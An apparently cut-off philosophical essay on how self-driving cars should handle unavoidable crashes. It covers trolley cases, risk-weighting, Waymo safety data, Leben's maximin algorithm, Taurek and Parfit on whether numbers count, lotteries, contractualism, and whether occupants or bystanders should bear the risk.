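| Brake in lane | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| Swerve towards the cyclist | −0.52 | −0.78 |
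| Steer into the barrier | −0.55 | −0.825 |

Any weight above about 1.2 would change the best manoeuvre from swerving to braking. An engineer could not determine from any amount of sensor data whether the weight should be 1 or 1.5.

Keeling is right that risk does not make trolley cases irrelevant. Nyholm and Smids are also partly right, because we cannot use cases whose outcomes are certain to decide whether a 48 per cent risk to one person is worse than a 30 per cent risk to each of two, or whether maximising expected utility is the right rule, which many philosophers deny. An ethics of crashes therefore needs a theory of risk from somewhere else.

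### Software that learns

1. Answers based on trolley cases are explicit rules for a programmer to write into the car.
2. Driving software commonly learns its behaviour from data and contains no such rules.
3. So cars cannot make decisions in accordance with those answers.

Himmelreich (2018) warned of a gap between ethicists who think in rules and engineers who train neural networks. Roff (2018) similarly argued in *The folly of trolleys* that anyone who understands the mathematics behind how self-driving cars learn will find many other design choices "far more morally important".

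Keeling concedes that this objection is "decisive" against one use of trolley cases, the ready-made crash algorithm. Such an algorithm takes a description of a crash and returns the permitted manoeuvres. The philosopher Derek Leben designed one that compares everyone's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest. It requires explicit rules, and the car must know how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive.

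Keeling may concede too much about rules. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues published in 2022 scores paths with an explicit formula, and a programmer can add a moral weight to such a formula even if neural networks supply the predictions. The lack of knowledge is harder to overcome. Hölzer reports that current systems cannot reliably detect age, sex or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are in front of them. Children and other small people are harder for the sensors to detect.

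Keeling defends another use of trolley cases with a distinction from the literature on utilitarianism. A criterion of rightness explains what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a method for deciding what to do. A utilitarian can believe that good results make acts right and still advise people not to calculate, because people who act from gratitude or kindness may do more good. Similarly, a moral theory can explain what makes a car's manoeuvre right without being a program the car runs. Engineers, philosophers and other interested parties would consult the theory while designing the car. They might run a learned planner through thousands of simulated emergencies and retrain it if it steered into occupied lanes too readily.

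This reply succeeds only if people can tell whether the finished software meets the criterion, because otherwise the theory will not change how the car drives.

### Dilemmas as tests

Some researchers in machine ethics have proposed testing software by giving it a set of dilemmas and counting how many it gets right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that they misunderstand what dilemmas are for.

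A benchmark consists of a dataset and a way of scoring performance on it. ImageNet, for example, has over 14 million labelled images, and an image-recognition system is right when its answer matches the label. Moral dilemmas have no such labels, so researchers usually substitute data from the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people whom a car should spare in imagined crashes. A car that scored well against those data would match what people say they prefer, but that would not show that it does what it ought to do. Philosophers invented trolley cases to bring out conflicts between intuitions, so a theory could try to explain them.

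LaCroix and Luccioni go further in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) and argue that no benchmark for ethics is possible. A benchmark would need moral facts to score against, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any. Even if there are, the rare and dangerous situations that matter most are the ones a model is least likely to have seen. They also worry that a company whose car scored highly would advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's.

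The objection is a convincing reason not to use survey answers as an answer key. But LaCroix's claim that dilemmas have no right answer "by design" cannot be true of every trolley case. Keeling's argument against the harm-only view depends on the surgeon acting wrongly, and almost everyone agrees that he does. A test could include a few cases as clear as that one. Failing them would reveal a serious fault in a car, although passing them would show very little. A regulator could also test whether cars obey a particular law without taking a position on moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni prefer to talk about "values" rather than "ethics", because "values" makes people ask whose values they are.

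### Moral choices in ordinary driving

Himmelreich would rather philosophers studied mundane traffic, such as a car approaching a pedestrian crossing with poor visibility or turning left across oncoming traffic. Driving slowly protects a pedestrian who may not be there and delays everyone behind. The stakes are tiny each time, but a fleet repeats these manoeuvres constantly. If its cars passed cyclists ten million times a year, a setting that changed the chance of a fatal collision by one in a million per pass would change the number of deaths by about ten a year.

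Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 specialists in automated driving what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into thirteen categories, including risk, legal compliance, efficiency and comfort. They then showed a video of an automated car taking a commuter to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty.

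Only one expert, the only one who specialised in law, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others thought it should cross the line. They said that a car following closely can make a cyclist nervous, and that a queue of frustrated drivers creates its own dangers. Nearly everyone put safety first, but some cited it as a reason to wait and others as a reason to overtake. The interviewers had asked what the car *would* do, so opinions about what it *should* do came only from those who volunteered them. The researchers also used a small sample, recruited through their own contacts and referrals. Still, the specialists were strikingly ready to let a car break a traffic rule when no one's life was at stake.

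Trolley cases don't help much with the cyclist, because the standard ones leave out both delay and slight risks. The hard question is how much delay and irritation for many people can justify a slight extra risk to one person.

### The driving record

Researchers can now study how driverless cars behave in large numbers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas.

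| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% | 36 |

These are the company's own figures. They count crashes regardless of fault, and the human benchmark for injuries includes an upward adjustment for crashes not reported to the police. An independent study also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

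The record supports the engineers' view that prevention matters most, since a prevented crash poses no dilemma. Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists also fell by at least as large a proportion as injury crashes in general, so the totals don't support the worry that automated cars will protect their passengers at other people's expense.

Waymo's crash record cannot show how often its cars have had to choose between victims, or what they did. Crash counts leave out the paths that the planner rejected. Deaths are also too rare to reveal a pattern. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* gives the American death rate for 2024 as 1.19 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about three deaths would be expected if humans had driven Waymo's entire distance.

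In August 2026 David Twohig, a former Waymo engineer, called the trolley dilemma a myth. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports his argument that an automated car could in theory never end up unable to prevent an accident, to which the French site added a sceptical "Vraiment ?" ("Really?"). Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016) reported much the same view ten years earlier.

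Taken literally, Twohig's claim is wrong. Waymo's figures imply that its cars were in about 180 injury crashes, whoever caused them, and no driving skill would save Goodall's boxed-in car from the truck behind it. Twohig may have meant only that a careful car will hardly ever have to choose whom to hit, which fits the record well. But somebody has to decide how careful the car should be. A car that crawls past every parked van will face almost no dilemmas but will delay many people, so engineers who avoid the trolley problem this way have to answer Himmelreich's question instead.

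### Braking by default

Automated cars need a rule for emergencies, even rare ones. In December 2025 Hölzer, a doctoral student in Hamburg who also works on driving ethics for Mercedes-Benz, argued that cars should brake rather than swerve until they can reliably estimate how much risk a swerve adds and whether that risk is acceptable. He says they often can't do this at present, because other road users may react unpredictably and the car may not have detected all of them. A car that leaves the road may also lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. UN rules for automated lane-keeping already permit evasive manoeuvres only under strict conditions.

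This is a better argument for staying in lane than the claim that the car would only be letting people die, but uncertainty alone doesn't favour braking. If the planner's estimate for swerving is as likely to be too high as too low, the expected number of deaths from swerving in the three-option example is still 0.52, against 0.62 for braking. Braking is safer only if the planner, on average, underestimates the deaths from swerving by over 0.10 more than it underestimates those from braking.

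Hölzer's examples suggest that sensor errors do tend to make swerving look safer than it is. A person whom the sensors have missed can make a swerve more dangerous than it looked but can hardly make it safer, and the sensors have usually had longer to observe the car's own lane than the space it would swerve into. This is a good reason to make braking the default and to require that any alternative look much safer, but not to forbid swerving into an empty lane when the sensors have a clear view of it.

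Sometimes braking is not the safest option. Goodall's car at the traffic signal has already stopped, so only driving forward would help, if a gap opened ahead. On the two-lane bridge, a car that brakes still collides head-on with the bus, and in Keeling's motorcyclist case, the pedestrians die if the car brakes.

Waymo's data may show the danger of a car following too closely. Its vehicles had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than expected, but only 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169. Those 88 make up about half of the company's remaining injury crashes. Some of them may be cases where the robotaxi hit the car in front, so the figure doesn't prove that braking was the cause, but a braking rule would probably affect this type of crash most.

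A car that stops when in doubt can also cause trouble after the emergency. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that left a third of the city without traffic signals. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff to confirm before going on. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer, and several cars stood at the same dark intersections with hazard lights flashing while human drivers drove around them. Nobody was hurt, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that night, but a row of stationary cars could have blocked a fire engine.

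## Counting lives, protecting the worst-off and giving equal chances

A rule that cars should brake unless another path is much safer requires a way to measure safety when the people in danger have conflicting interests. In the three-option example, braking is the safest manoeuvre for the occupant, while either of the others would spare the pedestrians. Harm minimisation selects the manoeuvre with the lowest total expected harm. Maximin selects the one under which the worst-off person has the best prospects, and a lottery chooses at random. All three principles are impartial because they don't depend on who the people are, but they differ on what a car should do given the same figures.

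### Adding up expected harm

If only deaths count, swerving towards the cyclist has the lowest total (0.52), followed by hitting the barrier (0.55) and braking (0.62).

Utilitarians use modest-sounding premises to argue for minimising expected deaths. One person's death is as bad as another's, so two deaths are worse than one. We ought to prevent the worse outcome, and when we don't know what will happen, we should weight each outcome by its probability. The conclusion ignores how the harm is spread, so a manoeuvre that gives one person a 0.48 risk of death counts as equal to one that gives each of 48 people a 0.01 risk.

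Small errors in the risk estimates can also change the ranking. Swerving ranks above the barrier by only 0.03, so it would rank below it if the cyclist's true risk were 0.52 instead of 0.48. Planners probably can't estimate risks that precisely.

### The argument from everyone's own interest

People who reject utilitarianism can still have a selfish reason to want cars to minimise harm. In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that nobody can know which position they will occupy in a future crash, so a rational person should treat every position as equally likely. That person's chance of dying is then the expected number of deaths divided by the number of people involved, so it is lowest when the fewest deaths are expected. The economist John Harsanyi had similarly argued in 1953 that people who might turn out to be anyone would choose a utilitarian distribution of goods.

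This argument is ex ante, meaning it is based on each person's prospects under a rule before anyone knows who will be hurt. With four people in the three-option example, each person's chance of dying is 0.13 if the car swerves, about 0.138 if it hits the barrier and 0.155 if it brakes. All four would choose swerving, even if none of them believed that two deaths are worse than one.

But people are not equally likely to be in each position, since some cycle to work every day and others never cycle. The table gives the chance of death for four imaginary people, assuming each is involved in this emergency once. The percentages are each person's chances of being the occupant, one of the pedestrians or the cyclist.

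| Person | Brake | Swerve | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be any of the four (25%, 50%, 25%) | 0.155 | 0.130 | 0.138 |
| Never cycles (33%, 67%, 0%) | 0.207 | 0.013 | 0.183 |
| Mostly cycles (10%, 30%, 60%) | 0.092 | 0.292 | 0.055 |
| Mostly rides in cars (80%, 10%, 10%) | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.440 |

The keen cyclist is about three times as likely to die under a rule of swerving as under a rule of braking, and would rather the car hit the barrier. The person who never cycles gains a great deal from swerving. Roughly speaking, swerving is better than braking only for people who expect to be one of the pedestrians more than 1.6 times as often as the cyclist.

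John Taurek (1977) illustrates this problem in *Should the Numbers Count?* with a volcanic island whose inhabitants are considering buying an evacuation ship together. If nobody knows where they will be during an eruption, they could all agree to send the ship to the larger group, since this gives each of them the best chance of rescue. But if most of them live in the north and a few in the south, the southerners would be paying the same as the northerners for a worse service. They might demand an equal chance of rescue, a lower price or some other benefit. Taurek thinks it would be sophistry to tell them that it would simply be better if more northerners survived.

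In *Innumerate Ethics*, a reply to Taurek, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1978) says that in such a case the many should pay the share of the few. By the same reasoning, a town that let cars swerve towards cyclists would owe cyclists something in return, such as protected lanes. If the lanes kept them out of enough emergencies, even keen cyclists might be safer than under a rule requiring cars to brake. No manufacturer can offer this bargain by itself, although its programming choices shift risk from one group of road users to another, as Berkey (2020) stresses in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*.

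A proposal from the MIT Media Lab would make people's positions more equal by running automated vehicles as shared transport, like buses. Anyone would then be as likely to be in one vehicle as in another or on foot, so the public could more easily agree to minimise harm. This would help with conflicts between passengers and pedestrians, but people who cycle every day would still know that they were more likely than others to be the cyclist in a collision.

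Alternatively, we could ask people to choose as if they did not know how they travel. The argument would then support harm minimisation again, because the cyclists would be ignoring the fact that made them object. But it would no longer show that the rule is good for each actual person, which was its appeal to non-utilitarians.

The argument may also justify too much. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris described a "survival lottery", in which a computer picks a healthy person at random to be killed whenever that person's organs could save at least two patients. If nobody knows who will fall ill, the scheme lowers everyone's chance of an early death, yet most people find it appalling. Unlike Harris's doctors, the car may kill somebody whatever it does. But if the lottery is wrong, lowering everyone's risk is not enough to justify a rule.

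### Taurek's coin

Both arguments for harm minimisation assume that the number of deaths matters, either in itself or because it affects each person's chances. Taurek denies that it matters in itself. He uses Foot's case of a scarce drug, where one patient needs the whole supply and five others need a fifth of it each. If all six were strangers to him, he would toss a coin, giving each of them a 50 per cent chance. He would do the same if it were fifty against one.

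Taurek calls the one patient David and supposes that he owns the drug. Most people would agree that David may take it himself, and that the five would be murderers if they killed him for it. But Taurek argues that if David may put his own life first, somebody else who owned the drug could also choose to give it to David. He concludes that nobody has a duty to save the five unless they have promised to or have some other special obligation.

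He also asks for whom five deaths are worse than one. They are worse for the five, but David's death is worse for David. Each of the five would lose one life, and that loss is no greater because four other people die too. If Taurek could save either five objects or a sixth of equal value from a burning house, he would save the five because together they are worth more to him. He thinks people are different because a person's death matters chiefly as a loss to that person, and nobody suffers the combined loss.

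Parfit replies that David's permission to save himself is "agent-relative": David has it because the life at stake is his own, and a stranger who would lose nothing either way does not share it. Most of us think that a person may save their own arm rather than a stranger's life. If third parties always had the same permission, we would be allowed to save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Taurek accepts this conclusion, but few other people would.

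Parfit defends adding up different people's losses. One person can suffer more from fifty headaches than from a single migraine. He argues that we understand what "more suffering" means in that case, and that it means the same when fifty people have one headache each. Taurek had written that saving the larger group fails to show equal concern for everyone. Parfit answers, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

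Parfit's first reply seems right, since Taurek gives no argument against agent-relative permissions. The second is less complete, because it shows that we can understand a sum of losses, but a person can understand the sum and still not care about it.

### Breaking the tie

Kamm and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon tried to defend saving the larger group without adding up losses. Suppose we can save either Ann, or both Ben and Carl. If the choice were only between Ann and Ben, their claims would balance, and we could toss a coin. If we still toss a coin when Carl's life is also at stake, we do what we would have done without him, and he can complain that his life made no difference. His claim should therefore break the tie, and we should save him and Ben.

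In 2000 the philosopher Michael Otsuka objected that this argument adds up claims. Carl's claim is no stronger than Ann's, so on its own it only balances hers, just as Ben's does. It breaks the tie only when we consider it together with Ben's, which is what Kamm and Scanlon hoped to avoid. Carl's complaint still has some force, but it's hard to see how it could persuade someone who, like Taurek, compares people's claims strictly one at a time.

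Kamm and Scanlon's tie-breaking argument also applies only when the competing claims are equally strong. In the three-option example, swerving gives the cyclist a 0.48 risk, while braking gives each pedestrian a 0.30 risk. If a greater risk gives a person a stronger claim, the cyclist's claim is stronger than either pedestrian's, and the number of pedestrians is irrelevant. The argument would therefore not support swerving, even if Otsuka were wrong.

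Cohen (2014) argues in *Don't Count on Taurek* that Taurek's position leads to inconsistent choices. A case Taurek mentions in a footnote suggests how. Suppose we can save Ben alone, Ben and Carl together, or Ann alone. If numbers don't count, saving Ann is on a par with saving Ben, and also with saving Ben and Carl. But saving Ben and Carl is obviously better than saving only Ben. Taurek could reply that by "on a par" he means only that we may choose either option, not that they are exactly equal in value.

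Zach Barnett's *Save the Five* has a better argument against the coin. Somebody has rolled a die, but nobody has seen the result. Of six people numbered one to six, the person whose number came up will go to a small island, and the other five to a bigger one. We must decide now where to send the only rescue ship. Barnett's premise is that we ought to raise a person's odds of surviving whenever doing so makes no difference to anybody else. He then divides the decision into six:

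1. For person 1, we could arrange a rescue that works only if the die showed 1, or one that works only if it did not. The second gives her a 5/6 chance of survival instead of 1/6 and affects nobody else, so we should choose it.
2. The same reasoning applies to each of the other five.
3. If we choose the better odds for all six, we save exactly the five people whose numbers did not come up. That is the same as sending the ship to the bigger island.

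Taurek might agree but say that everything changes once we know who is on which island. Barnett asks what we would have to learn. It would be strange if our duty to save the five disappeared because we found out that the sixth person's surname came second alphabetically. Perhaps detailed knowledge of the people's lives would matter, but we rarely have that when we rescue strangers.

A programmer is in much the same position as Barnett's rescuer, since the people in a future crash are strangers and the car doesn't recognise them. But the argument depends on each person having better odds under the rule, and a daily cyclist has worse odds if cars swerve towards bicycles. Barnett thinks that the rescuers' knowledge matters, rather than that of the people in danger. This doesn't remove the problem, because programmers also know that the same people regularly ride bicycles. His argument gives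 a good reason to minimise deaths when chance decides who is in which group, for example when a car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. It gives much less support to a rule that regularly puts the risk on one type of road user.

### Leben's algorithm

The American philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing what their own place in it would be. He thought they would protect themselves against the worst position. In 2017 Derek Leben turned this idea into a procedure for cars:

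1. Estimate every person's probability of survival under each available manoeuvre.
2. Find the lowest probability under each manoeuvre.
3. Choose the manoeuvre whose lowest probability is highest.
4. If several manoeuvres tie, set the tied probabilities aside and compare the lowest of those that remain. If nothing remains to compare, choose at random.

In the three-option example, the lowest chance of survival is 0.70 if the car brakes, 0.52 if it swerves and 0.45 if it hits the barrier. The algorithm therefore brakes. It ranks hitting the barrier last, whereas harm minimisation ranks braking last.

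Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a harder case. A car carries one passenger, and four pedestrians stumble into the road. If the car slows down in its lane, each pedestrian has a 0.05 chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 0.01 chance. In either case, the others have a 0.99 chance. The algorithm compares the lowest survival chance under each option, 0.05 and 0.01, and stays in lane. Staying in lane gives 3.81 expected deaths, against 1.03 for swerving. If the 0.05 and 0.01 were swapped, the algorithm would swerve, whereas harm minimisation would require swerving in both cases.

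To handle ties, Leben's original method sets aside every instance of the tied value. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, explains why this was a mistake. Suppose that one action gives three people benefits of 1, 2 and 2, and another gives them 1, 1 and 2. If we set aside all the 1s, we compare two 2s with one 2, so the method ranks the actions equally. But the first is better for the second person and worse for nobody. Leben now sets aside only one tied value at a time, a rule called leximin, which correctly ranks the first action higher.

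This technical repair has a large effect on trolley cases. If either one person or five people will certainly die, the original method ends in a random choice, as Taurek would want. Leximin cancels one death on each side and saves the five, because letting them die would mean four more deaths. Leben cites Scanlon's point that a person has a real complaint if we lump their fate together with other people's. The number of people therefore matters for Leben only when the losses are the same size, and in a real crash two people's estimated risks will hardly ever be identical.

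Harsanyi thought Rawls had misunderstood what self-interested people would choose. Leben illustrates the dispute with a choice between giving six people 10 units of some good each, and giving one of them 120 and the rest nothing. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six can expect 10 units from the first distribution and 20 from the second, so they should choose the second. Leben agrees that this follows if they know how many people are in each position. But he prefers a "thick" veil that also hides the numbers. They would then know only that somebody may get nothing, and that this could be five people or five million. He also argues that leximin solves cooperation problems that utilitarianism does not.

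The thick veil would make a cautious rule more attractive, but it's hard to see why we should use it here. The planner has to count the people in its way before it can estimate their chances of survival. Hiding that number when we justify the rule would withhold information that the people affected would want.

### A small gain for one and large losses for many

Maximin can require large sacrifices from many people for a small gain to one. Suppose a car has two possible manoeuvres. The first gives one person a 0.10 chance of survival and twenty others a 0.99 chance each. The second raises the one person's chance to 0.11 but lowers everyone else's to 0.12. Leben's algorithm selects the second, although the expected number of deaths rises from 1.10 to 18.49. Leximin selects it too, because it considers the next-lowest probabilities only when the lowest are tied.

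The three-option example has the same feature. If twenty pedestrians were in the road instead of two, each with a 0.30 risk, the algorithm would brake even though braking would cause about six expected deaths and swerving would still cause 0.52.

Keeling rejected Leben's algorithm in a 2018 reply that draws on the standard theory of rational choice. One of the theory's axioms, the Archimedean property, implies that no outcome is so bad that we should refuse every gamble involving it, however small its probability. People seem to accept this, since they take a tiny risk of death for a trivial benefit when they cross a road to buy coffee. Someone who followed maximin, which judges every choice by its worst possible outcome, would stay at home if that carried no risk of death, though in fact it does. Leben can answer that there are no probabilities behind a thick veil, so the axiom doesn't apply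 there. The objection therefore has force mainly against people who think we should use the probabilities we have, as a planner does.

A further difficulty is that the algorithm distributes probabilities of survival, while Rawls's theory is about "primary goods", the things everyone needs whatever else they want. Survival is plainly a primary good, but it is less clear that a probability of survival is one. Someone with a 0.30 risk who comes out unhurt has lost nothing except perhaps some peace of mind, and two people with the same risk may have very different fates.

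Philosophical Disquisitions reports Leben's answers to two other objections. The first is that the rule rewards vulnerability. The algorithm protects a passenger in a flimsy car more than one in a sturdy car, so people might neglect safety. Leben replies that such emergencies are rare and that precautions help in all other emergencies, which seems right. The second objection is that letting more people die is counterintuitive. He answers that every rule, if followed consistently, has some counterintuitive results. This is true, but it doesn't show that those results are all equally bad, and 17 extra deaths for a gain of 0.01 is a very bad result.

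Leben predicts that cars that minimise total harm would have fewer collisions overall, while maximin cars might have fewer fatal ones. The second prediction is doubtful if the harm-minimising cars count only deaths, because choosing the lowest expected number of deaths in each emergency should also produce the fewest deaths in the long run if the estimates are accurate. Maximin is better defended as a principle of fairness, and planning software can include it as one term among several.

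### Drawing lots

Taurek's coin is an equal lottery, because everyone has the same chance of being saved. In 2004 Jens Timmermann proposed a weighted lottery, in which we draw one of the six patients' names at random and save whichever group that person belongs to. The five then have a 5/6 chance of being saved and David has a 1/6 chance. The expected number of deaths is three with the coin, about 1.7 with the weighted lottery and one if we save the five without a lottery.

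Lotteries are more complicated when every manoeuvre leaves several people at some risk. In the three-option example, a weighted lottery could draw one of the four people at random and have the car do what is safest for that person. If two manoeuvres were equally safe for them, the car would choose the one with the lower total risk. It would swerve half the time and would brake or hit the barrier a quarter of the time each. A lottery that equalised the risks would instead have the car brake in about 48 per cent of such emergencies, swerve in 30 per cent and hit the barrier in 22 per cent. Each person would then have a 0.144 risk of death before the draw.

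| Rule | Expected deaths | Lowest chance of survival before any draw |
|---|---|---|
| Always brake | 0.620 | 0.70 |
| Always swerve | 0.520 | 0.52 |
| Always hit the barrier | 0.550 | 0.45 |
| Weighted lottery | 0.553 | 0.76 |
| Equal-risk lottery | 0.575 | 0.86 |

Both lotteries do better than braking on both measures. Someone who accepts maximin because they want the best guarantee for themselves should therefore prefer the equal-risk lottery to Leben's algorithm, which randomises only as a last resort. A utilitarian would still always swerve, because the equal-risk lottery causes about five more deaths per hundred emergencies.

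Parfit accepts that tossing a coin has some merit because it gives everyone a chance. If we can save only one of two people and their claims are equal, we lose nothing by tossing one. But we would not toss a coin to decide between saving one stranger's life and saving another's arm, even though that would give the second person a chance to keep the arm. He thinks David's chance is outweighed in the same way. It is David's bad luck to be alone, but Parfit argues that "making more depend on luck will not abolish bad luck".

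Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes a position between Taurek's and Parfit's. The number of people saved matters, but fairness may matter more than a small difference in numbers. In Lawlor's example, it might be right to toss a coin to choose between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001. This approach seems sensible for the three-option example, where the weighted lottery adds 0.033 expected deaths compared with always swerving and cuts the cyclist's risk from 0.48 to 0.24. A lottery is much harder to defend when the difference in deaths is as large as in the case of the twenty pedestrians.

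Randomness also has practical drawbacks. Other road users are safer if they can predict what a car will do, and an investigator can't easily tell a fair draw from a fault unless the car records the draw. The bereaved might find it harder to accept a death decided by a random number, although the cyclist was also in the next lane by chance.

### Ex ante and ex post contractualism

A lottery improves everyone's prospects before the draw, but afterwards the car still heads towards somebody. Contractualists disagree about whether the prospects or the outcome matters. Salein (2025), in *Leaving Principle Contractualism Behind?*, gives the usual statement of Scanlon's theory: an action is morally required if anyone could reasonably reject every principle that would let people omit it. A person objects to a principle by pointing to the burden it would place on them individually. When the burden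 is a risk, an ex ante contractualist discounts the objection by the probability that the harm will happen. An ex post contractualist gives full weight to the harm that somebody will suffer, even if nobody yet knows who.

Johann Frick defended the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In one of his cases, a million children will die of a virus unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a permanent limp. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Parents who cared only about their own child might well choose the second vaccine. An ex post contractualist has to reject it, because about a thousand children will die and their complaint is far more serious than anyone's complaint about a limp. Yet we accept some risk to children's lives when we let them ride in cars, for reasons much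 less important than avoiding a permanent limp.

Barnett identifies another strange result, in which some versions of ex post contractualism favor lowering one person's chance of survival without raising anyone else's. In his die case, sending the ship to the bigger island guarantees that one person dies and has a complaint. Suppose we instead give person 1 the worse odds and everyone else the better odds. Then there is a 1/6 chance that all six survive and a 5/6 chance that two people die. On those versions of ex post contractualism, this option is better because it is no longer certain that anyone will have a complaint. But the expected number of deaths rises from one to about 1.7, and person 1's chance of survival falls from 5/6 to 1/6.

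The ex ante view has trouble with schemes like Harris's survival lottery, which improve everybody's prospects by killing someone at random. Frick answers that a scheme must be justifiable to each person at every stage at which somebody has to act. The lottery fails when a doctor must kill a particular person, who by then has nothing to gain from it. His critics can reply that this gives up much of the ex ante view, since good prospects for everyone at the start are no longer enough to justify a scheme.

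It is unclear how to apply Frick's test to a car, because nobody makes a further decision between writing the rule and the crash. If we count the moment when the car detects the cyclist as a separate stage, she can object to a 0.48 risk, and neither pedestrian has an equally strong objection to braking. If only the programmer's decision counts, we compare people's risks over all their journeys. The keen cyclist faces a 0.29 risk if the rule is to swerve, and the person who never cycles faces a 0.21 risk if the rule is to brake. The cyclist still has the stronger objection, but the gap is much smaller and would change if people travelled differently.

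## Occupants, bystanders and those who caused the danger

Besides the size of her risk, the cyclist in the three-option example can object that she is riding lawfully and did nothing to cause the emergency, whereas the pedestrians are crossing against the signal and the occupant chose to travel in a heavy machine. Harm minimisation, maximin and lotteries all ignore these facts, but we often think a person's relation to a danger affects how much protection others owe them. A manufacturer may owe something extra to its customer. People who use dangerous machines may have to accept more of the risk, and people with no part in the danger may have a special claim not to be drawn into it. Someone who created the danger by breaking a rule may have a weaker claim to protection than everyone else.

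### The maker's duty to its customer

A chauffeur who drove an employer into a wall to spare a stranger would seem to have betrayed the employer's trust, and a manufacturer that sells safe transport might owe its customers similar loyalty. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that passengers may see the car as acting on their behalf, and so expect it to give some priority to them and their families, as they would themselves. Evans and colleagues don't conclude that only the passenger matters.

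The argument is most persuasive when the passenger and one other person face about the same risk. It is much less persuasive in Berkey's case of a bus that has swerved into an automated car's lane on a narrow cliffside road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly try to swerve back, with a 90 per cent chance that the bus will then go over the cliff and kill all 31 people aboard. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its only occupant has a 10 per cent risk of death and the bus will almost certainly be safe. Always putting the customer first would mean accepting about 28 expected deaths to spare one person a 10 per cent risk of death. Loyalty has limits in other jobs too. A bodyguard may shield a client, but not by pulling a passer-by into the line of fire.

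Berkey's main objection is about fairness. If automated cars are expensive at first and favour their occupants, richer people will get most of the safety gains. He thinks manufacturers should spread the risks of the road as equally as possible unless they have a compelling reason not to, such as reducing the total harm. One could reply that manufacturers already sell large SUVs, which protect the people inside and are more dangerous to everybody else, and few people think this is wrong. Berkey finds it troubling, and suspects we overlook the problem because making most products safer for the buyer doesn't endanger anyone else. Robotaxis may ease his worry about wealth, since people can buy a single ride, but they don't affect the case of the bus.

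According to Berkey, no manufacturer may be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants. Once one company does so, the others are probably permitted to follow, because buyers would otherwise switch to that company. The duty is fragile because a company probably gains most by being the first to break it, and Berkey would prefer a law.

### Choosing to use a dangerous machine

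In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020), the philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that a self-driving car should by default favour the people outside it. Kauppinen borrows the idea of liability from the ethics of self-defence. A person is liable to a harm if they have forfeited their right against it by something they did, so that the harm would not wrong them. They can be liable without being to blame for anything.

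In his central case, Jerry keeps his automated car in perfect order, but one day freak circumstances send it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit her or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Kauppinen argues, roughly, as follows:

1. Someone who chooses to use an automated vehicle, when the alternatives aren't unreasonably costly, should know that it may put other people in serious danger.
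2. A person who chooses to take such a risk is liable to some degree if the danger comes about.
3. A sunbather in a park is not liable to harm from traffic.
4. A third party who can direct an unavoidable danger towards either a liable or a non-liable person should, other things being equal, direct it towards the liable one.
5. The programmer is a third party.
6. So the programmer should by default direct the danger, or the larger share of it, towards the user.

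A human driver in Jerry's position might be allowed to save herself, because it may be too much to demand that people give up their own lives. The programmer's life is not at stake, so the programmer does not have this excuse. Since Jerry was careful, his liability is low, and ideally he and Janey would share the danger. One crash can't be split between them, but the car can choose at random which of them to endanger. Kauppinen suggests perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering Jerry and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey.

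Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued that a user whose car crashes did nothing different from other users and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck removes blame but not liability. He adds that his rule requires each user to accept only a minute chance of dying to spare someone else, which is far less demanding than requiring a particular person to accept almost certain death.

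A harder problem is that many occupants didn't choose the risk in the relevant sense. Kauppinen excuses people whose alternatives would demand an unreasonable sacrifice, such as a driver taking a heart-attack patient to hospital. Children made no choice, and some disabled people may have no other way to travel. Kauppinen also relies on comparing users to managers, who share responsibility for what their staff do. The comparison is weaker for a robotaxi passenger who only typed in an address than for an owner who maintains the car.

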